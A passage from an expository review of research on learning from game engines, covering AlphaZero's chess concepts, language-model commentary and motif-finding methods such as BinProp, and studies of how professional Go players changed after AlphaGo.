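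This difference matters a few moves later. White's queen captures a pawn on d4, and Black moves a knight to g4, which opens the line from Black's bishop to the queen. White takes the knight and lets the bishop capture the queen. After recapturing, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn for the queen, or seven points for nine by the textbook values, with no immediate compensation for the deficit. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. jk_182 agrees with both assessments and adds that the pawn on h6 makes Black's usual plan of advancing the f-pawn less effective.

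In the other published puzzle for this concept, which looks quite different, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 on move 21. In one continuation, it later pushes the b-pawn to b4, in front of its own king on b1, gives that pawn up, and sacrifices a knight four moves after that. The grandmaster missed the queen move too. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that the queen protects f4, keeps a black knight out of e4 and supports the push to b4, which they called "not natural".

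Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept linking a provoked pawn move and a quiet queen move is the use of tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the moves have in common. They also fitted a graph linking the new concept to labelled ones, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing material. A reader commenting on *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* complained that nobody states the concept that the two positions supposedly share. jk_182 replied that the concept is AlphaZero's own and that the graph shows the human concepts closest to it.

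That reply may be correct, but it gives a player nothing to apply. "Use tactics against weaknesses to improve your pieces" would fit a large share of good plans in chess, as would the broad rules for attacking play that Aagaard published. The improvement on this concept is also weak evidence that the player grasped it. A player who learned nothing and kept solving such puzzles at the overall pre-lesson rate of one in four would get at least two out of four right about 26% of the time.

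The preprint also discusses a concept that a grandmaster didn't learn, but the main text of the journal version leaves this out. In one of the concept's puzzles, AlphaZero pushes a pawn to g4 on move 33, and in another it pushes a pawn to a4 on move 18. Players often advance pawns on the wings, so they would need to learn when to do it as AlphaZero does, and a handful of examples fits many different conditions. We can't tell from this trial whether four puzzles were too few to find the right condition or the vector doesn't represent anything a person could use.

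### A principle, a style or a readiness for odd moves

jk_182 doubts that much learning took place. In his view, strong players often know the relevant idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. The queen sacrifice fits this account well. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues say themselves, and the difficulty is in seeing five moves ahead that a pawn on h6 turns a lost position into a good one. If calculation were the whole obstacle, though, it would be hard to explain why the scores rose, since looking at a dozen solutions shouldn't make a world champion calculate better. It might make one calculate moves that would otherwise not get a second look.

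Schut and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the lesson could have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think top players are less open to this effect because such players routinely search for unobvious ideas. But these players had just missed 39 of 52 puzzles, so there was plenty of room for priming to improve their scores. The puzzles also came from positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero tended to prefer another move. Distrusting the first move that comes to mind would therefore help a player on these puzzles, though it would lose points in ordinary games.

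The scoring adds to the problem, because agreement with AlphaZero measures fidelity but does not directly measure validity. A grandmaster who found a different and equally strong move got no credit. A grandmaster may also have had good reasons to avoid AlphaZero's move, since human opponents get tired and run short of time, while AlphaZero's training rewarded it only for results against itself. The published supplement contains all the puzzles, so anyone could now use Stockfish, whose current versions are much stronger than the one AlphaZero beat, to check how often AlphaZero's move was the only good one. But nobody outside the project can check whether the grandmasters' other answers were mistakes, because their solutions remain private.

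A control group would have helped most. The researchers gave the pupil networks one, in the form of random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the human trial had no counterpart. Since the players studied different concepts, each could also have solved some of the others' puzzles, which would have required no additional participants. Together with some positions where the natural move is best, this would have separated the possible explanations:

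| What the player learned | Puzzles for the taught concept | Puzzles for other players' concepts | Positions where the natural move is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principle | Better | No change | No change |
| AlphaZero's style | Better | Better | Little change |
| A readiness for odd moves | Better | Better | Worse |

The trial only measured the first column, where all three explanations predict the same result. The pupil networks provide weak evidence about the second column. Studying the prototypes for one concept also helped them with random positions, as we would expect if they had learned a style. However, a network that adjusts its weights may generalise very differently from a grandmaster.

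Some of the researchers' comments also point towards a style. They speculate that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. Sadler and Regan had already drawn similar lessons from reading the games. If these are the lessons a player takes away, the search through the activations found new examples of them but no new principle. The grandmasters probably got better at predicting AlphaZero's choices in positions of this kind, but there is much less evidence so far that they learned any particular concept.

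Teaching experiments with ordinary players have used stricter designs. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught forks and pins through puzzles in which the learner has to find two correct moves. Some learners got useful explanations, some got none, and some got placebos that looked like explanations but didn't explain anything. Forks and pins are far easier than AlphaZero's plans, but the same design would work for teaching those plans to grandmasters. The placebo could be AlphaZero's analysis of random positions, presented exactly like a lesson on a concept.

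### Naming a concept and checking that it is there

Schut and colleagues chose to teach by example partly to avoid having to describe the concepts. Been Kim, a member of the group, has since argued that people need new words to describe them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out that a familiar label encourages people to assume that the machine's idea is the same as theirs. A good word also has to be neither too specific nor too broad. They consider "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" nice to know but too vague to be of much use, while a complete record of the network's computation is too specific. In their view, people still do not understand the general concept behind move 37.

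Hewitt and colleagues describe the chess concepts as successfully taught, but a trial without a control group can't establish that. They also haven't coined a word for any of these concepts. Their own experiments are with language models, for which they trained new words that control, for example, the length of an answer. A new word for a chess concept would be useful if players who had learned it agreed about where it applies, but the word alone wouldn't produce that agreement.

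*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a suitable test. In its example, a person learns an imaginary "superhuman chess concept 23" from examples and quizzes, then predicts whether the machine will detect the concept in new positions. The person doesn't have to find a move, which removes most of the calculation that jk_182 suspects of causing the grandmasters' misses. The test could be adapted to the concepts of Schut and colleagues, which belong to sequences of moves, by showing the player two lines and asking which contains more of the concept. The lines should have about the same value, or a strong player could score well just by picking the better one.

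Outside researchers can't run such tests on AlphaZero because its code and games are proprietary. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted the idea of dynamic concepts to the open-source Lc0. He trained a small network to split Lc0's activations into features, with one group for what a chosen and a rejected line have in common and another for what sets them apart. He then tested whether a linear probe could use the features to classify positions as coming from a chosen or a rejected line. Of the positions the probe classified as chosen, 58% were correct, and it found 57% of all the positions from chosen lines. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two kinds were equally common. The two features he selected as examples seem to respond to the safety of pieces and to threats by a rook, both of which beginners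 know.

These results don't contradict Schut and colleagues, who looked for concepts that each apply to a small share of positions, whereas Poupart's probe had to work on all positions. But they don't provide independent evidence of unknown concepts either. It is also unclear how far Schut's concepts extend, since, as Lomasov and colleagues note, the study used only positions from standard chess. One could test this by finding prototypes of a concept in Chess960 games and checking whether a pupil network trained on the standard prototypes improves on them too. If it did, the concept would extend beyond familiar openings and pawn structures.

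The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask about their own. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting them play a move against the program and see its reply. The player who preferred the bishop on e3 could then try the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn still on h7, watch it fail, and write down the condition that makes it work.

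## Can language models state the principles behind engine moves?

Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero that nobody has put into words. Language models, by contrast, can fluently give reasons for any engine move, such as a threatened piece, a weak square or a plan. But these reasons may be false, or they may be true of the board and unrelated to why the move is good.

### A true remark that explains nothing

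In Go, a move gives atari when it leaves an enemy group with a single liberty, threatening to capture the group next turn. The opponent usually has to answer, but if the threatened stones are worth little, the opponent can give them up and play somewhere more valuable. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) collected 500 such positions in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*. KataGo estimated that the player who gave atari had a 3.8% chance of winning on average, compared with 47.9% after the best move elsewhere. A player who followed a recommendation to give atari in these positions because it threatens some stones would probably lose, even though the threat is real.

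Chen and colleagues also built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in where one stone is placed, so that a certain move gives atari in one position but not in the other. They tested LoGos, a language model that plays Go and explains its moves, after training it further on Go terms. It labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and most often called it atari in both. When LoGos wrongly labelled a move as atari and clearly preferred either that move or a better one, it chose the mislabelled move 91% of the time, compared with 50% when it did not label the move as atari. Such clear preferences were rare, and the researchers did not test whether the label caused them.

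An explanation can also be too vague to be wrong. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which describes LoGos, discusses a move that cuts Black's stones apart and punishes Black for overreaching. LoGos's explanation was instead that the move was "establishing a solid base for our side in the lower right", a description that fits many moves.

Software can at least check the facts in commentary. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) split commentary on 325 chess moves into small claims and had a language model check them with chess tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong when writing without such tools and 9.2% with them. But the tools didn't help it find the important ideas. Its commentary covered 44.6% of the expert annotators' points when it wrote without tools and 44.0% with them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did improve, from 45.3% to 58.3%,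 the best result of any model.

### Earlier commentary systems

*Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on more than 298,000 moves with comments from an online forum. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) trained a chess engine and a comment generator together. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the chess engine Leela to evaluate a move and suggest a better one, and used the language model only to word the comment. Human judges preferred its comments to the 2018 system's at least 72% of the time.

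Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, also used Leela's activations. They fitted probes for 21 of Stockfish 8's concepts, measured each concept before and after a move, and told the language model GPT-4o which had changed most. Five strong amateurs rated the correctness of comments on 50 moves from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.36 alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 with the concepts as well, close to the 0.62 for human forum comments. The improvement came from fewer simple errors, such as references to pieces that weren't there. Mistakes about long-term advantages affected 28% of comments both with and without the help. A move can also change a concept sharply without that change being what makes the move good, and the study did not test for this.

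Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge from a language model and an engine. Hebbar and colleagues found that it gave 4.9 out of 5 to a comment in which two of the three main claims were false. The judge's scores distinguished a fluent model from a clumsy one, but among GPT-5.4's comments, it rated the mostly false ones and the others relevant equally often.

### Look-alike positions

Press and Golubev replaced the judge with a test on new positions. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and a weaker alternative loses it. Stockfish then played on from both moves along several plausible lines. For each starting position, they kept 12 later positions in which the advantage was intact (positives) and 12 that followed the weaker move (negatives). All 24 are quiet, with no check and no obvious capture available.

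They then added eight nearby negatives, the look-alike positions that would also work for testing the pawn on h6. Each matches a position that keeps the advantage, except for the last move by each side.

A language model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes motifs, each written as a small program that answers true or false for any position. The researchers run each motif on 24 positions that the model hasn't seen, eight of each kind. The motif should be true of the positives and false of the others, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies:

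score = min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

One example is the motif "Black has a pawn on d6". In the positions shown to the model, the pawn is on d6 after the better move and not after the weaker one, so the motif separates them perfectly. But the pawn is also on d6 in the nearby negative, where the advantage is gone. If this pattern held in all 24 new positions, the motif would correctly classify all 8 positives and all 8 negatives, but none of the 8 nearby negatives. Its average accuracy would be 67%, but its score would be 0.

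Most motifs that models wrote on request failed in this way. Anthropic's Fable 5 proposed the motif that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5, which was true of every nearby negative. A few did much better, including one by Anthropic's Opus 5 that scored 87.5%. It holds if White has a pawn in Black's half of the board while all of Black's knights and bishops are still on their own side.

### How BinProp collects motifs

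BinProp, the method that Press and Golubev propose, builds a stock of motifs before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from online games between strong players. In half of them the player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns, and in the other half behind by the same amount. In each of 100 rounds, a language model proposes one motif f, and the evaluator measures

Δ(f) = share of winning positions where f holds − share of losing positions where f holds

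The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference (Δ) of 56 percentage points. A motif must have a Δ of more than one point to be kept.

The evaluator also rejects any candidate that overlaps an existing motif by more than 70%, unless the candidate has a higher Δ, in which case it replaces that motif. One candidate described certain favourable exchanges of pieces and held in 10,870 winning positions. All of them were among the 61,523 winning positions in which the player was ahead in material, so the overlap was 100%. The candidate's Δ was 9.7 points, against 56 for the material motif, so BinProp rejected it. The model receives the reason for each rejection, often with positions where its motif went wrong, and tries again. It may write any test that runs quickly, whereas the logic programs that learned chess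 tactics had to work within a fixed vocabulary.

To explain a move, BinProp looks for motifs that fit the four positives and four negatives. Fit is the lower of the share of positives where the motif is true and the share of negatives where it is false. BinProp multiplies fit by Δ and picks the three motifs with the highest scores. A material lead with a fit of 50% would score 0.28, while a bishop-pair motif with a Δ of 4 points and a perfect fit would score 0.04, so the formula strongly favours broad motifs.

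### What the scores show

The table gives average scores in percent, first for motifs that a model wrote on request and then for motifs from BinProp. All the models except those by Anthropic and OpenAI have openly available weights.

| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 → 29.6 | 15.9 → 31.4 | 35.5 → 24.1 | 26.9 → 32.7 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 → 29.1 | 19.0 → 30.1 | 42.5 → 48.3 | 30.0 → 32.7 |
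| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 → 25.4 | 18.1 → 30.3 | 37.1 → 49.7 | 29.7 → 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 → 23.3 | 14.1 → 29.9 | 35.9 → 50.6 | 23.1 → 33.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 → 21.6 | 14.1 → 27.4 | 41.5 → 52.8 | 25.3 → 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 → 21.4 | 5.1 → 14.9 | 13.0 → 35.2 | 8.6 → 29.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 → 20.5 | 24.5 → 30.0 | 39.3 → 50.2 | 27.5 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 10.9 → 26.4 | 37.8 → 40.1 | 20.4 → 23.3 |

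BinProp raised the score in every case but one of 32, Fable 5 in draughts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain in chess could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.8 points.

A program that answered true or false at random would, on average, outscore every chess result in the table. It would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35%. Real motifs can do worse than guessing because positions from the same game resemble one another, so a motif that is wrong about one nearby negative is often wrong about all eight. Some of BinProp's gain could therefore come from replacing motifs that fail completely with motifs whose answers vary erratically between similar positions. Counting the high scores would help settle this, because guessing would reach 75% only about once in 330 tries.

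Press and Golubev offer some evidence that the score measures chess knowledge. They drew random sets of ten motifs, weighted the motifs so that their sum predicted Stockfish's evaluation, and checked how often the sum ranked a continuation of the better move above one of the weaker move. Sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). This makes it unlikely that the scores are mostly noise. But both measures are higher when motifs separate positives from negatives, so some of the correlation comes from how the measures are defined.

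The researchers suggest that better selection or better motifs could improve the results. If someone who knew the answers picked the best motif for each position from those BinProp had selected for all eight models, the average would rise from Fable 5's 29.6% to 66.0%. However, the best of 24 random programs, picked the same way, would average about 60%, so most of that rise may come from choosing with hindsight.

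It is also unclear which parts of BinProp help. In short runs with four models, three did better when they proposed every motif without seeing earlier attempts or feedback. Three short runs with each of four models, one of them also in the first group, gave mixed results. The ranking formula did no better than choosing at random among motifs that fit the eight positions shown. The check for fit does help a great deal, since dropping it cut Qwen3.5's score from 17.8% to 1.6%. BinProp most plausibly works because it has a stock of motifs tested on many positions and discards those that don't suit the position at hand. A model working on request sees only eight positions, so the comparison with BinProp can't show whether a better method or more data explains the difference.

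For comparison, Fable 5 also wrote commentary using the method of Kim and colleagues and translated its claims into motifs, which scored 5.1%. The low score doesn't mean the commentary's statements about the position were false, because the commentary wasn't meant to contain general claims and any comment that wasn't successfully translated scored zero.

### Which explanation do masters prefer?

Fifteen titled players, from national masters to International Masters, compared explanations of why one position was better than another. Both explanations in a pair came from the same model, one with BinProp and one without, and the players didn't know which was which. They preferred the BinProp explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the study doesn't rule out that they had no preference.

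On questions where all the players agreed, the preference for BinProp was 74.6%, with an even wider interval. Press and Golubev point to this rise, but it would appear even if the players chose independently. If each chose BinProp 60% of the time, pairs who agreed would favour it 69% of the time, and groups of three who agreed would favour it 77% of the time. The results by score difference are more informative. On questions with at least 75% agreement, players chose the higher-scoring explanation 64% of the time when the scores differed by at least 25 points, and 77% of the time when they differed by at least 75.

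The players also didn't see the program that the test had scored. They read a text produced afterwards from the facts that made the program answer true. For one motif by Opus 5, these facts include a white bishop on d3 that attacks g6 and h7. The program also sets how many pieces must attack near the king and how many weak squares there must be. A reader who learns only about the bishop would have to guess when such an attack is enough.

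### Has BinProp found anything new?

The eight models' chess collections contain 192 motifs, and players would recognise nearly all the ideas. Most of the collections include a material lead and the bishop pair. The Go motifs include an estimate of territory from nearby stones and a count of the stones in groups with only one or two liberties. Press and Golubev single out some unusual motifs. One by GLM-5.2 counts material only on the 16 central squares and requires a two-point lead there. Another, by Opus 5, compares the share of each side's legal moves that would put the moved piece at risk. The exact measurements may be new, but the first motif is a version of central control, and the second describes an opponent running out of safe moves.

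This isn't surprising, since language models learn about chess mainly from what people have written. The loop also rewards motifs that are common in winning positions and different from earlier ones, whether or not people already know them. The researchers measured uniqueness only by comparing the models' motifs with each other. To test for novelty, researchers could start with a formula built from Stockfish 8's handwritten concepts and keep only the motifs that improve the formula's predictions. Masters could then say which of those motifs they already knew.

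Even AlphaZero's pawn on h6 is hard to find in the collections. The closest match is probably a GPT-5.5 motif that holds if the player has a favourable trade of the queen for other pieces, or a dangerous advanced pawn that is passed or near the enemy king. Its Δ is 2.6 points, but that figure doesn't measure the contribution of the pawn near the king separately. GPT-5.5 combined several ideas in 37 of its 44 motifs, and Fable 5 did so in 19 of its 20. Such motifs cover more positions, but each is more like a list of principles than a single one. A high score doesn't require combining ideas, since 20 of Opus 5's 30 motifs concern a single idea and it scored almost as well as Fable 5.

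Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three Go motifs that hold after it but not after KataGo's three best alternatives. With dozens of motifs to choose from, a few might fit this pattern by chance, and Press and Golubev did not test these three on other positions. Hendriks's criticism about working backwards from a known move could apply here.

### Positions, not reasons

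A motif describes the positions that a good move leads to. Press and Golubev say their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning, and BinProp doesn't use activations. BT4 once missed a checkmate because of its response to a pawn on g2, and comparing the resulting positions could not have revealed that.

The motifs, like the piece values fitted to AlphaZero's games, may accompany an advantage without causing it. Testing against nearby negatives removes some of these accidental associations, but a motif that passes can still be a result of the advantage.

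The motifs are also of limited practical help in finding moves. The positives come 8 to 26 single moves after the starting position, counting both sides, and Stockfish supplies the moves in between. A player who learns that a move eventually leaves the opponent's pieces passive would still have to calculate about that far ahead to find it. The motifs may be more useful for judging the position at the end of a calculation. A weighted sum of them resembles Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation.

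*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tests explanations by whether they help someone play. An engine works out the best moves against several strong replies, and a language model turns them into a written plan. Thirty students solved puzzles with no plan, with a plan by the language model o3, or with the solution text from a chess manual. The table gives their average winning chances at the end, according to Stockfish.

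| What the student received | Opponent always plays the best reply | Opponent plays whichever of three strong replies the student handles worst |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 45% | 44% |
| o3's plan | 60% | 51% |
| Text from the manual | 57% | 53% |
| Best possible result | 72% | 72% |

Plans clearly helped, but o3's plans lost about half of their benefit when the opponent could depart from the main line, much as a memorised line does. When the researchers tested o3 as a player on another set of puzzles, it scored 62% without help, 61% when told only the theme, such as a fork, and 81% when given a full plan. On the test by Press and Golubev, however, plans of this kind scored less than 3%. A good plan for one position consists mostly of moves that are of little use in other positions.

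*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) comes closer to connecting an explanation with an engine. Its model, QUEEN, joins a small language model to a Leela network so that the language model can read the network's activations at every layer. QUEEN first learns to answer questions about the board. It then explains the positions that follow its best candidate moves, combines these explanations into one for the current position, and trains on the result. After seven rounds, its estimated rating was 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast online games, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071.

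Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, success on tactical puzzles, and a language model's assessment of their coherence. A model could do well on all three and still give the wrong reason for a good move. Because QUEEN reads Leela's activations, researchers could test its reasons directly, for example by removing the direction for king safety in positions where the stated reason is an unsafe king. If both the recommended move and the stated reason changed, and removing random directions of the same size had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the explanation reflects what determined the move.

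## Did human players learn principles or memorise moves?

Most people who learn from an engine see only its moves and evaluations, not concept vectors or written motifs. Professional Go players have studied this way since 2017, and their games can be used to test what they learned. Archives have dated records of professional games from long before and after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, and an engine can grade every move by the same standard. Tournament rules forbid engines during play, so unless players cheat, any improvement must come from something they remembered or understood.

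### Seventy-one years of graded moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded nearly 5.9 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo chose its own move in every position, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's move is

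quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo gives 52% after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player scores 97.

Shin and colleagues compared players with themselves across the years and found that the quality of their play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. A possible exception is the first ten moves, which seemed to get slightly better in the 1980s and then worse again. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't see how good they were.

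The second measure is novelty. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the archive, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50. Scores should fall over time, because a growing archive leaves fewer new sequences to find. They fell until superhuman engines arrived, and then jumped.

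To connect the two measures, the researchers fitted

quality = β₁·after + β₂·new + β₃·after·new + adjustments for player and move number

where "after" is 1 for moves played after superhuman engines arrived, and "new" is 1 for a game's first new move. The fitted values are β₁ = 0.60, β₂ = −0.61 and β₃ = 0.52. The table adds them up, counting from ordinary moves in the earlier period.

| | Ordinary moves | First new move of the game |
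|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman engines | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman engines | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Players got much better at departing from known sequences of moves. A new move used to lose 0.61 points more than an ordinary one, and the difference has shrunk to about 0.09. The paper's title attributes the overall improvement in play to novelty, but better new moves directly account for only a small part of it. Each game has only one first new move, so a gain of about half a point on that move, averaged over 60 moves, contributes less than 0.01 to the total improvement of about 0.6.

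### What the memorisation tests rule out

Players could have achieved this by memorising the engine's moves, either whole sequences or the best move in each likely position. Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had improved too, so they concluded that copying the engine's choices could not fully explain the improvement. This would be convincing if the remaining moves were of the same kind in both periods, but memorising changes which moves remain. Suppose that a player makes ten moves, and then learns the engine's answer in three positions where old habits had been costing four points each:

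| Moves | Points lost on each before | Points lost on each after |
|---|---|---|
| Four that always matched the engine's | 0 | 0 |
| Three old habits | 4 | 0 (they now match) |
| Three others | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the moves that don't match | 2.5 | 1 |

The moves that differ from the engine's seem to improve by 1.5 points, even though the player has learned only three answers. The test therefore rules out memorisation only if the moves that players replaced were no worse than their other moves that differed from the engine's. Comparing positions where players rarely matched the engine in either period would largely avoid this problem.

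A move that differs from KataGo's may also come from another engine. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined an online match in which a young professional later admitted to using a program. Over her first 50 moves, she lost 1.02 points per move compared with the grading engine's choices, against 2.35 in her other games. The measure clearly detected the cheating. The remaining loss also shows that a player with an engine's help need not match the grading engine's moves, though she may not have used the program on every move.

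The next test used moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game in the archive contains, so a player can't have memorised the best move for the whole board. Move quality still rose, which is good evidence that players hadn't just memorised complete openings.

But a whole-board position that nobody has seen before can still contain familiar corner sequences. Standard sequences of eight moves in each of the four corners take up 32 moves, so someone who had memorised new corner sequences would play better well beyond move 20, even in new positions. Players can also prepare follow-up moves for many of these sequences.

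Shin and colleagues also looked at the reply a player made just after the opponent had left the engine's line. These replies improved too, so memorising a single line and nothing around it can't explain the improvement. But serious preparation also covers the likely departures, since players can use an engine to analyse any move. Most departures probably come early. Even if 70% of opening moves matched the engine's, only about a quarter of games would begin with four matching moves in a row, and replies to the third or fourth move are among the easiest to prepare.

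The remaining tests concern novelty. New moves that differed from KataGo's choice also began to appear earlier in games. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from engine games to the archive and dated them just before superhuman engines arrived, so that a move copied from these games would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty hardly changed, so players were evidently not replaying whole engine games. They could still have been combining memorised parts. A player who knows four corner sequences and can use any of them in each corner has up to 256 arrangements available without inventing a move.

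### Fewer corner patterns

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied 80,952 instances of patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. The pattern that became the most common after 2017 had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%. Previously common patterns quickly fell out of use. By the engine's estimates, the new patterns are also fairer to both sides, as standard sequences are meant to be.

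Professionals now choose from a much smaller set of patterns. The four most common made up 8 to 13% of the total in the years before strong engines became public, and up to 37% afterwards. Choi and colleagues also added up the squared shares of all patterns, which gives 1/n when n patterns are equally common. This sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

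This is consistent with the rise in novelty because the two studies measured different things. Shin and colleagues compared whole-board sequences with earlier ones, and the new patterns made those sequences unfamiliar. Choi and colleagues compared corners with one another and found that they had become more alike.

The convergence looks like memorisation. Players who had learned only that corners are worth more than people thought could act on this in many ways, so playing the same eight moves suggests that they copied particular sequences. But even a player who fully understands a position may have only one good move, as in Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5. Players' use of time is better evidence of memorisation. They now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later moves, as one would expect if they knew the patterns before the game.

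The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that it takes great skill to absorb moves that come without explanations. Top players may also simply prepare more, or they may meet one another more often and have to know the same lines.

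The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He measured how much the mix of first two moves differed from the year before. The difference spiked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and moves 3 to 5 showed the same pattern. Variety in the first two moves was lowest in 2012, before any superhuman engine existed. Beheim concludes that engines caused a brief and modest disturbance.

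The first two moves usually claim two corners, so his measure would miss most later changes within those corners. He also mapped openings to a depth of 50 moves and found no new clusters after AlphaGo, but those clusters mainly reflect the first three moves. Together, the studies suggest that players kept their broad opening plans and replaced many of the details.

Some of the agreement between human players and engines can't come from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of games, in which people's moves gradually came to match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. Players were approaching these moves by themselves long before the match rate rose sharply in 2017. Brinkmann and colleagues offer copying as a hypothesis only for that sharp rise.

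Go players also followed authorities before AI. Beheim recounts that in 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening. Professionals stopped playing the move soon afterwards, although it had a respectable record.

### Who improved, and in which part of the game

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) graded 749,190 moves, the first 30 of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when Leela became the first public engine stronger than any professional, players' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, and players made a third fewer errors, meaning moves that cut the chance of winning by at least ten points.

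Players of all levels improved, weaker ones slightly more. The loss fell by up to 49% in the bottom fifth of the rankings and by up to 45% in the top tenth. Age made a clearer difference than rank. Players who were under 27 in February 2017 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and their winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because the younger group was still maturing.

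Younger players also came to match the engine more often. The figures below are their gains relative to older players.

| The player's move was | Extra increase among younger players |
|---|---|
| The engine's first choice | 3.1 percentage points |
| One of its first three choices | 2.5 |
| One of its first five choices | 1.8 |

The engine's first choice is also one of its top five, so the share of moves matching its second to fifth choices must have fallen by 1.3 points. More than a third of the extra exact matches therefore replaced moves that the engine already ranked in its top five. This is what we would expect if younger players were recalling specific moves. If their general judgement had improved instead, they should mostly have replaced bad moves with good ones, although there may have been few bad moves left to replace so early in the game.

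The advantage of youth fades quickly after the opening. It averaged 0.203 points per move over moves 1 to 30 and 0.050 over moves 1 to 180. Excluding the first 30 moves leaves an average of about 0.02 over moves 31 to 180, about a tenth of the advantage in the opening.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a study of 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals, also suggests that players memorised moves more than they learned principles. Shin and colleagues found a marked improvement in moves 1 to 50 but no detectable improvement in moves 51 to 140, where players lose the most. Players may have improved a little in these later moves without it showing in the results. An error lowers a player's chance of winning more in a close game than in a lopsided one, so if better openings keep games close for longer, the same mistake at move 100 now counts as a larger error. But a general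 principle about when to leave a group and play elsewhere, for example, should help most in the middle of the game, where the gains are small at best.

All of these results are consistent with opening preparation, largely the study of corner patterns and the moves around them, but such preparation doesn't have to be rote learning. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, told an interviewer that engines had made the old group reviews after games almost meaningless, because an engine shows at once how much each move hurt the player's position. A player who sees thousands of moves graded like this may develop a better feel for similar positions without memorising any of them or being able to state a rule. The quality scores can't distinguish this feel from knowledge of a principle.

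### Was it the engines?

Engines are the obvious cause given the timing, but the studies disagree about when the improvement began. In the Korean data, little changed between AlphaGo's match and October 2017, when the open-source engine Leela Zero came out. Choi and colleagues put the start at the release of Leela in February of that year. They estimate a gain of only 0.22 points in the first quarter after that release and a larger gain in each later quarter, and such a gradual start is hard to date exactly.

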